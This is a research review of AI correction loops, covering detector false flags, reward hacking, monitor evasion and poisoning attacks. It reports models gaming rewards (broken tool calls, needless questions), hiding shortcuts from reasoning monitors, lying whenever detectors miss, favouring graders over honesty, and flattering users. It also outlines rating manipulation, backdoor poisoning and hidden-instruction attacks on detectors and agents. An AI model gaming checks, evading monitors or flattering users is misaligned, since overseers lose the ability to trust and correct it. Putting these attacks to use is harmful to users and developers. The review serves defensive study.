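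These experiments provide only indirect evidence about false flags, because the refusals spread from requests that were correctly labeled as harmful. A false flag would directly teach the model to refuse a harmless request, and the same similarities should spread that refusal to other harmless requests. The results would probably be worse, but none of these studies measured by how much.

A detector that looks only for dangerous outputs would also miss the damage if the edits made the model refuse harmless requests. A refusal is unlikely to trigger it, so the number of flags would fall as the model became less useful, and the team might conclude that its corrections were working. To notice the problem, the team would need to test the model on harmless requests or look at user complaints about refusals.

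### False alarms in live traffic

Companies publish some figures on how often their detectors flag content, but seldom on how often the detectors are wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that an earlier version of Anthropic's system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that the newer two-stage system flagged 0.05 percent of queries when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 without affecting the answers.

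Even if every one of those flags was wrong, the false positive rate would be only about 0.05 percent, far below the 1 percent in the example above. But the flag rate alone doesn't determine precision. At 0.05 percent, a million queries produce 500 flags. If 400 of the flagged queries were harmful, precision would be 80 percent, and if 100 were, it would be 20 percent. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) makes the same distinction for a system that screens AI agents, and notes that measuring false positives requires known labels or independent judgements on a sample of cases.

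Flag rates also vary between products. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and would trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that customers complained about refusals of harmless questions. A session can contain many queries, so the 5 percent figure can't be compared directly with 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic says it is trying to reduce false positives in the classifiers, which check every request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

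Updating the model can also change the detector's error rate. Some detectors are small probes that read the model's internal activity, and an update alters that activity while the probe and its threshold stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles its false positives or cuts them by half or more. In the million-output example, doubling the false positive rate would reduce precision from 8.3 to 4.3 percent. A team using such a probe should therefore measure its error rate again after each update.

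### How far the hospital results apply

The hospital models are most like a loop in which every flag automatically changes the weights. Their worst case, where every false prediction enters the training data, is a fair description of that loop. Keeping the original data, limiting false positives and having people correct some of the labels should all help for the same reasons as in the hospital case. The similarity is even closer if a company trains its detector on the detector's own flags, because the detector, like the hospital model, is then trained on its own false predictions.

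A language model's mistakes are often easier to check than mistakes in medicine. Nobody can find out how a patient would have done under different treatment, but a reviewer can reread a flagged answer months later and decide that it was fine, because the detector's error doesn't change the answer. A team can therefore recover from bad labels if it keeps the original outputs and has them judged independently.

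The implications of the results on model size are less clear. Language models are much larger than the networks in Adam and colleagues' study, which suggests that they could easily learn a detector's mistakes. But they start with far more knowledge, and their updates usually continue from existing weights, while the hospital models were retrained from scratch. The figures of 0.19 and 0.09 are specific to one hospital task and shouldn't be used as limits for a language model's detector.

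Model editing also has a rough parallel to contamination bias. After a successful edit, later outputs no longer contain examples of the old fault. If a team goes back to an older checkpoint and trains it only on recent outputs, the fault may return because the new data contain no corrections for it.

### Failures that nobody flags

In the million-output example, the detector also misses 100 faulty outputs. The correction loop never edits the model in response to these, and people reviewing the flags won't find them. The loop could make these faults worse if the team treats every unflagged output as a good example for further training, because the model would then learn from them. Adam and colleagues note that errors amplify in the same way when missed cases, rather than false alarms, corrupt the labels. The model may also learn to produce the kinds of faults that the detector misses.

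The 100 missed faults are spread among 989,110 unflagged outputs. Reviewers checking these at random would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one fault, which is almost as much work as reviewing every flag.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) looked for a more efficient way to find a safety classifier's mistakes. Their method uses two small probes of the classifier's internal activity, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts, to estimate the chance that a verdict is wrong. It then reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, it caught between 29 and 81 percent of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. In three of the six combinations, it also increased the share of safe items blocked, by up to 7 percentage points. When faults are rare, that increase could mean a great many new false flags.

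They also used these estimates to monitor for new kinds of harm. In 100 runs, they gradually added examples from a category the probes had not seen in training. The monitor raised an alarm in all of them, typically when the new category had reached 11.5 percent of the traffic. It also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without any new harm. A fault affecting 0.1 percent of outputs would be far below the level at which the monitor usually reacted.

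After an alarm, people or a trusted model would label a fresh sample, and the system would use the labels to update its probes. In 79 of 100 simulated cases, this restored performance without changing the classifier's weights, using a median of 600 labels. In one case where updating the probes failed, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier. The fine-tuned classifier caught 6.3 percentage points more of the unsafe items on average, but it blocked too many safe ones in four of five training runs. Updating the probe as well fixed this in all five runs. Fine-tuning a detector to catch more faults can therefore create false flags, which a correction loop has to avoid.

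Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences in which they introduced several new categories of harm one after another and updated the monitor's baseline for normal traffic after each repair. Two sequences ended when a new category, material harm in one and fraud in the other, did not trigger an alarm. The system requests labels only after an alarm, so an operator would have no evidence about whether the new category was doing any harm.

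## Can the model learn to avoid being flagged instead of improving?

A model can learn to avoid flags without improving. When an update penalises flagged outputs, every other output becomes relatively more likely, including the faulty ones that the detector misses.

Suppose that on difficult requests, each update halves the probability of answers that the detector flags, relative to all other answers. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer.

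| Kind of answer | At the start | After ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 | 79.8 |
| Faulty, and the detector catches it | 75 | 0.3 |
| Faulty, but the detector misses it | 5 | 19.9 |

The model has improved a lot, but a fifth of its answers are still faulty and the detector flags almost none of them. The result is much worse if users slightly prefer the faulty answers that the detector misses. If each update also raises the weight of those answers by 10 percent, they make up 39 percent of all answers after ten updates and 97 percent after fifty, while the flag rate stays close to zero.

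A model can learn to avoid being flagged without intending to. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal way to work out which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The danger is greatest when the model learns from scores. It is smaller with an edit like ROME's, because the editor supplies the right answer, but a team that tried several edits and kept whichever one stopped the flags would also be selecting for avoiding detection.

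### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor first used live reinforcement learning on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next change as they type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

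0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours making no suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25 percent. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the model had mostly dropped suggestions they would have rejected.

Staying silent for zero reward was useful in Tab, but a similar zero reward caused trouble in Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described Composer's five-hour training cycle, which draws its rewards from billions of tokens of users' sessions with the current version. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is training. Data from earlier versions would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point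 where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reported these changes:

- Edits that stayed in the user's code: up 2.28 percent
- Dissatisfied follow-up messages: down 3.13 percent
- Response delay: down 10.3 percent

These gains are modest, and Cursor gave no baselines. The first two also measure users' reactions, which the loop trains on, so they are weaker evidence about faults that users don't react to.

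#### Broken tool calls

Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. Attempting a task with a 30 percent chance of success earns −0.4 on average, so the model does better by making a broken call, which is discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example they would then earn −1, and attempting the task would always be at least as good. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

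#### Too many questions

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised it for asking too many questions. Without a fix, the share of responses containing an edit would have fallen steeply. Cursor caught this by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

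The edit rate was useful here because it showed the fault while the reward looked fine. A team that watched only the reward would have seen a model making fewer bad edits.

### Do real users expose the tricks?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, since any flaw in how the data is collected or scored can be exploited. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulation only raises the score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, which exposes the problem much as a bug report would. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

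This argument works fairly well for the two faults Cursor found, because a programmer notices when an assistant breaks off a task or keeps asking needless questions. Even so, Cursor's staff had to change the reward before it penalised either behaviour.

The argument is much weaker for faults that users can't see. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but stores passwords unsafely. The user tests the page, keeps the code and moves on, which counts as a success on both of Cursor's published measures of user reaction. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw might stay hidden for a year. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. That should help with code that doesn't work, but it won't reveal a flaw the user doesn't know how to look for.

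### When users reward the fault

Users can also like a fault that they notice. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the shift towards flattery worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

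Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). It released the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy being agreed with today but a month later regret the decision it encouraged, after the rating has already gone into training.

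OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the damage came from user ratings. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once. It reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. A model could then reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less.

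Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

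If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number that were silent rose from about 11 to 46, roughly a fourfold increase. A team that judged the run by the model's reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away.

In a comparable Google run, where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, although it comes from a single small run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since shortcuts can also become more common in ordinary reinforcement learning. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

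### Models that side with their grader

Cursor's and Google's models learned specific ways around a penalty. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. A grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs, and the paper includes monitors used after release, so its definition covers a detector in a correction loop.

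Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows its developers for as long as the two want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs in which they wanted different things:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what the grader rewards and what another party prefers. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences.
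2. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wants A and the other party wants B, and a second copy on documents with the two reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much more often the model did A when it believed that the grader wanted it.

The tests used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with no safety training. The first tests involved harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law grew during the run. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less during the run, so the later checkpoints had become more responsive to the grader in particular.

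The researchers then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it was trained on the documents, so it didn't learn to lie from them. The large change came from the model's belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9 percent figure might think the model had become trustworthy, even though its honesty depended on what it expected to be scored on. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

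In a correction loop, an update against flagged outputs might therefore teach such a model only what the detector checks. Rewarding one trick may also strengthen the model's general tendency to do what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained with rewards for tampering with tests. On a coding-style choice, this version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

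The finding that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, and found no such effect, so reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the method needs more adjustment.

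### Train on the detector or measure with it?

The most direct evidence on this question comes from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). They simulated raters who prefer a lie to the truth unless a detector catches it. The detector used the model's internal activity. A lie it missed scored 2, a truthful answer scored 1, and a lie it caught scored −1.

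If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns an average of:

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is more than 1 only when t is below one third, but models based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained with reinforcement learning lied in more than 85 percent of their answers when the detector's catch rate was below roughly 70 percent. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed, and each of those earned 2. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, one model lied in only 8 percent of its answers.

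Models that learned from a fixed set of answer pairs, instead of trying out their own answers, lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic catch rates. A strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also reduced lying. Cundy and Gleave recommend both methods, along with a catch rate above 90 percent and a monitor that plays no part in training. They used small models, one dataset and simulated raters, so the 70 percent threshold may not apply elsewhere.

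Catching more faults leaves fewer undetected ones that the model could learn to produce instead of improving, but it also produces many more false flags. In one pair of settings, raising the catch rate from about 68 to 91 percent meant raising the false positive rate from 0.1 to 1 percent. If 0.1 percent of outputs are faulty, precision (the share of flagged outputs that are actually faulty) would fall from about 40 to 8 percent.

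Human review can remove false flags, but the detector still influences training. Cundy and Gleave's scheme sends each flagged answer to a more careful rater. Lies the detector misses never reach that rater, so training can still reward them. A team that uses a detector only to choose which outputs people will correct is therefore still training on it to some extent.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a way to use flags without penalising the flagged outputs. Their method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from flagged cheating to a designated set of weights, which they remove after training. In their experiments, removing these weights could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed. They tested GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors, so it isn't yet an established alternative.

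For now, training on a detector makes most sense when the detector catches nearly all cases of a well-defined fault and the updates keep the model close to a trusted version. It is a poor choice for deception, flattery or hidden shortcuts, because the faults the detector misses may be the most harmful ones. A detector for these faults is more useful for measuring them than for training. The team then has to base its corrections on other sources, such as user complaints and people reading random outputs, which is slower and misses rare faults.

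A team with two detectors can train the model using one and measure it with the other, provided that the detectors miss different faults. Two classifiers built from the same labelled examples probably miss many of the same faults. The second detector also becomes less independent if the team repeatedly generates candidate models and releases whichever one that detector flags least.

If flags from the detector used in training fall by 90 percent, but flags from a second detector that isn't used in training and is meant to catch the same fault fall by only 10 percent, the model has probably learned to avoid the first detector. Training against the second detector as well might reduce its flags, but the team would then have no independent measure of whether the fault was gone.

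## How can an attacker cause harmful edits on purpose?

A correction loop changes a model in response to what people send it, so anyone who can cause a flag or influence the correction has some influence over the weights. Researchers call it poisoning when someone supplies data or feedback to make a model learn something harmful or false. The attacker doesn't need to break into the company's computers, because the loop accepts outside input by design.

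### What the attacker controls

| What the attacker controls | How it could lead to a harmful edit | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The attacker provokes a real fault, and the correction is too broad | Demonstrated for defences that store text rules, inferred for weights |
| Prompts, plus ratings or reports | The attacker praises false answers or reports good ones | Demonstrated for praise, only partly for reports |
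| The suggested correction | The attacker writes the answer that the model learns | Demonstrated |
| The detector's training inputs | The detector learns to flag harmless outputs, and edits follow | Demonstrated for the detector, inferred for the edits |

Some attackers want to plant a behaviour, such as repeating a false claim or writing insecure code. The evidence is strongest for this kind of attack.

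Other attackers may try to remove a good behaviour by reporting correct answers as faulty until the model stops giving them. *Membrane* (2026) tested the effect of false reports on a store of safety examples that an agent consults, with no change to the agent's weights. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8 to 15.4 percent. False reports could also get good examples dropped from the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all published attacks insert or replace content, and that hardly anyone has studied poisoning by deletion.

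An attacker could also try to degrade the model with a large number of edits. This threat is an inference from the experiments on collapse, which did not involve an attacker.

### An ordinary user with a rating button

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can write prompts and rate the answers but can't write the answers. The attacker can reward a false claim only when the model makes it, and if the model always makes it, more praise teaches it little. The researchers therefore used prompts that made the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one. They rated the false statement as good and the true one as bad.

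Their main model was Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, and they checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Zephyr produced the false statement in 68 percent of trials and Qwen in about 47 percent. Of the 2,000 examples in the standard training set, 200 (10 percent) were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Most of the experiments used KTO, a form of preference training that uses responses individually marked good or bad, much like thumbs up and thumbs down.

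The test questions left out the instruction to choose at random. Before the attack, Zephyr chose false claims about invented entities in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose them in 51 percent, or 65 percent if the attacker's prompts had also included the question the attacker wanted to affect. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a team that checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

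The attack on code is more worrying because it also worked on open-ended programming tasks. The researchers rewarded code that doesn't check a server's identity, which lets a third party intercept the connection. After training, 60 percent of the model's answers to these tasks contained the flaw. Users would seldom complain, because the programs still work.

The attack still worked when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose false financial news 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before any poisoning.

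#### Where the attack was weak

Invented facts and false news rarely appeared when the model answered in its own words. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40 percent of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test with half of 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave the false answer 16 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do, such as writing careless code, than to make it contradict what it knows.

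The attack was also much weaker under DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With the same data, Hillel and colleagues report 11 percent for multiple-choice questions and 5 percent for open-ended ones. These numbers are far lower than KTO's, although they call the effects comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap when a tenth of the DPO pairs were poisoned. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to the answers they generated.

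An attacker who can write the correction is much more dangerous. When Hillel and colleagues put their own question-and-answer examples into the training data, again as 10 percent of 2,000 examples, the model gave the false claim in answer to 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and 93 percent of open-ended ones. A feedback form that asks users to type the right answer would give an attacker this power if the company trained on the replies without checking them.

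The researchers simulated the feedback and trained open models, so the results don't show whether the attack would get past a company's filters. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that attackers could gradually shift a commercial model's behaviour by eliciting bad outputs and giving them a thumbs up, but doesn't demonstrate this.

### Why the count matters more than the share

A few malicious ratings could affect a model even among millions of honest ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with training documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model write gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents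 were enough, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Fine-tuning, which is closer to a correction loop, showed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

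Hillel and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Poisoned examples all push the weights in the same direction, while most honest examples concern other subjects and push in unrelated directions. Suppose each example moves the weights by one unit in a space of 10,000 dimensions. A hundred poisoned examples move them 100 units in the attacker's direction. Ten thousand honest examples with random directions each move them about 0.01 units along that line, some forwards and some backwards, so they mostly cancel and add up to about 1 unit. Honest examples on the same subject would push back much harder, so obscure subjects, which have few such examples, are probably the easiest to poison.

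#### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data made poisoned data more effective. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 that the model had written normally for other users answered 72 percent of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none otherwise.

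In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can link German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the hidden influence, which makes the name a better explanation for the German. Clarke and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, supported by a simple regression model.

Their attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, they trained Gemma-3-4b-it on outdated bird names, which can make a model write like someone from the nineteenth century. With 600 poisoned examples and many clean ones, the model wrote this way in 77.3 percent of its answers to prompts with the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same size, it did so in only 7.7 percent.

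A team could therefore train a trial model on a suspicious batch alone, see nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create a backdoor by mixing that batch with good data.

Although the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant, 250 won't necessarily corrupt every model. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether theirs would survive the full training of a commercial model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted harmful behaviour in AI agents. When 0.01 percent or less of the early training data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after later training.

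### Poisoning the detector

An attacker can also target the detectors that companies retrain. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked Rapid Response, a method they say Anthropic uses in its safeguards. Under this method, when a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules) slips past the detector, a language model writes variations of it, and the company trains the detector to recognise them all.

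The researchers hid instructions inside the jailbreaks that made the model that writes the variations produce harmless questions instead. These questions entered the training set labelled as unsafe. Eighteen poisoned jailbreaks supplied about 1 percent of the 6,000 training examples. The retrained detector then flagged every multiple-choice question or 98 percent of questions about professional law, depending on which the attack targeted. In several attacks that each targeted one subject, the detector flagged an average of only 4.7 percent of questions on other subjects, so an overall false positive rate might not reveal the problem.

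After a related attack, the detector missed up to 96 percent of harmful requests that mentioned a topic the attacker had chosen. Huang and colleagues ran these tests on Llama Guard 4, an open detector, not on Anthropic's system.

They also did not connect the detector to a loop that edits a model. If a company did, the model would probably learn to refuse legal questions, as it would after accidental false flags, except that the attacker would have chosen the subject.

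### A true flag that teaches the wrong lesson

An attacker can do damage even when the detector is right. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) tested a defence called SED, which reviews an AI agent's harmful actions and writes rules to prevent them. The researchers planted a hidden instruction in a workplace chat that the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent did so, and SED correctly flagged this as harmful. But its rule was too broad, so the agent began to refuse real users who wanted to add or invite people.

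One such incident cut the success rate on these legitimate tasks from 100 percent to 36 percent (18 of 50 runs). In a second batch of runs, the rate was 52 percent. Success on unrelated tasks stayed at 100 percent, and the defence still blocked the original attack. From a security team's point of view, SED had detected a real attack and learned to stop it.

SED stores its rules as text and does not change the model's weights. Applying findings about SED to weight edits is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because Xue and colleagues showed that training on correctly labelled harmful requests also makes models refuse harmless ones.

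The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Three recent models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted it, so SED had no incident to learn from. Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks, such as forging evidence to fool SED's judge and flooding its memory to hide a useful rule, and all five failed.

### What an attacker gains from a sequence of updates

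An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset gets one attempt, but in a correction loop the attacker can question each new version, check whether it repeats the false claim, and adjust the next batch of feedback. The attacker would see a new result roughly every ten weeks at the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, and could see nearly five a day on Cursor's five-hour cycle.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, set out this situation mathematically. Their simplest case is a system that estimates an average from a stream of numbers:

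θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηzₜ

- θₜ is the estimate after t updates.
- zₜ is the latest number. The attacker chooses it with probability ε, and otherwise it is honest.
- η is the learning rate, which sets how far one number can move the estimate.

The numbers that honest people send vary, so the estimate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. An attacker who can see the estimate sends a high number when it is already too high and a low number when it is already too low. An attacker who had to choose every number in advance could not do this.

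#### What the certificate guarantees

The researchers derive a certificate, a proven upper limit on the average harm over a long run of updates. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm done by an estimate θ, and let θ′ be the estimate after the next update. Choose any bounded function λ, and let M be the largest value that this expression can take for any θ and any number the attacker may send:

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

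E means the average over chance. The harm at each step is then at most M, plus the current value of λ, minus its expected next value. When we add up many steps, the intermediate values of λ cancel, and the average harm can't exceed M. Different choices of λ give different limits, so the researchers look for the choice that gives the lowest limit.

Suppose every number the attacker doesn't supply is 0, the attacker's numbers must lie between −r and r, and harm is the estimate's distance from 0. Choosing λ(θ) = |θ|/η gives M = εr. If r is 10 and the attacker supplies 1 percent of the numbers, the average error can't exceed 0.1, no matter how closely the attacker watches. If the attacker supplies 20 percent, the limit rises to 2.

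The guarantee holds only if there is a limit on the attacker's share of the inputs and on how extreme each input can be. A correction loop may have neither limit. On an obscure topic, one person could send nearly all the reports. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average harm, not the harm done by the worst single version.

Bose and colleagues worked out certificates for averages and for linear classifiers, including a simple reward model that scores the helpfulness of answers. They did not produce one for a language model's weights. Their work shows that a guarantee against an attacker who adapts is possible in principle, but an operator can't use it to determine how many malicious ratings a chatbot can tolerate.

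#### One bad batch

Another weakness of frequent updates is that each one uses little data. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers on one group of classes after another, without keeping the old images. The attacker could alter the images in one group but could not see the model or any other data.

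In one test, a model learned ten classes of photographs, two at a time. The researchers distorted all the images of one class in the third pair, so that the model could tell the two classes apart by the distortion instead of by what the photographs showed. By the end of training, accuracy on the earlier classes was 43.8 percent, compared with 62.3 percent without the attack, and accuracy on the later classes was 50.2 percent, compared with 63.9 percent. When a model learned all ten classes together, the same distortion changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than half a percentage point.

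The attacker had to distort nearly every image in the chosen class, which would be hard in a large dataset but easier in a small batch. Keeping examples from earlier batches weakened the attack, which is another reason for a team to mix old training data into each update. However, these were small image models, so the size of the losses is only weak evidence about language models.

#### Poison spread over several updates

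An attacker can also divide the poison between training stages. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning 2 percent of the examples that teach refusal. The backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time, but clean preference training reduced that to nearly zero. Poisoning 5 percent of the data for a later round of reinforcement learning also had little effect by itself. When the researchers poisoned both stages, the backdoor came back, so the clean training had evidently suppressed it without removing it.

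Clean training doesn't always help even that much. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the worked reasoning that models learn from, and further fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack's success rate only from 81 to 80 percent. A team therefore can't assume that its next clean update will repair an earlier poisoned one.

### Wearing the model out

An attacker may be able to ruin a model by reporting only real errors. A few hundred successive ROME edits can be enough to break a model, so if a company made one after every confirmed error, an attacker could collect real mistakes and report them all, and each edit would be justified. Editing methods that can handle thousands of corrections would make this much harder, and so would periodic retraining from a fixed checkpoint.

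An attacker could do damage faster by praising failed outputs. *Learning through Discernment* followed small models that trained every night on attempts a judge had accepted as successful. One version of the judge relied on users' reactions and counted polite remarks about failed attempts as approval. Three of the five models that used it collapsed after the first night of training on such attempts. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the attempts a model trained on strongly predicted how badly it ended up, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

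Those simulated users meant no harm, but an attacker could teach a model the same lessons on purpose by thanking it for its failures. Nobody has shown how many accounts this would take in a service that also has honest users. The models tested had at most 1.7 billion weights and learned from only 30 tasks a day, so a few bad lessons had a large effect.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to limit how much feedback each account can contribute. The limit should be a fixed number, because the count of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If an attack needs 200 ratings and each account can contribute five per update, the attacker needs 40 accounts. This makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, and it discards reports from careful users who find many real faults. A second limit, on how many corrections one narrow topic can receive per update, would help against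 attackers with many accounts. However, it would also delay the repair of a real fault that affects many people.

A company can also give less weight to feedback from sources it has no reason to trust. The evidence comes from agents that store memories outside their weights. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), scoring memories by their origin cut the success rate of poisoning from about 0.64 to 0.03, though forging the origin restored some of the attacker's success. *Membrane* reduced the weight of unvetted entries to a tenth, and the agent then stopped retrieving the planted ones.

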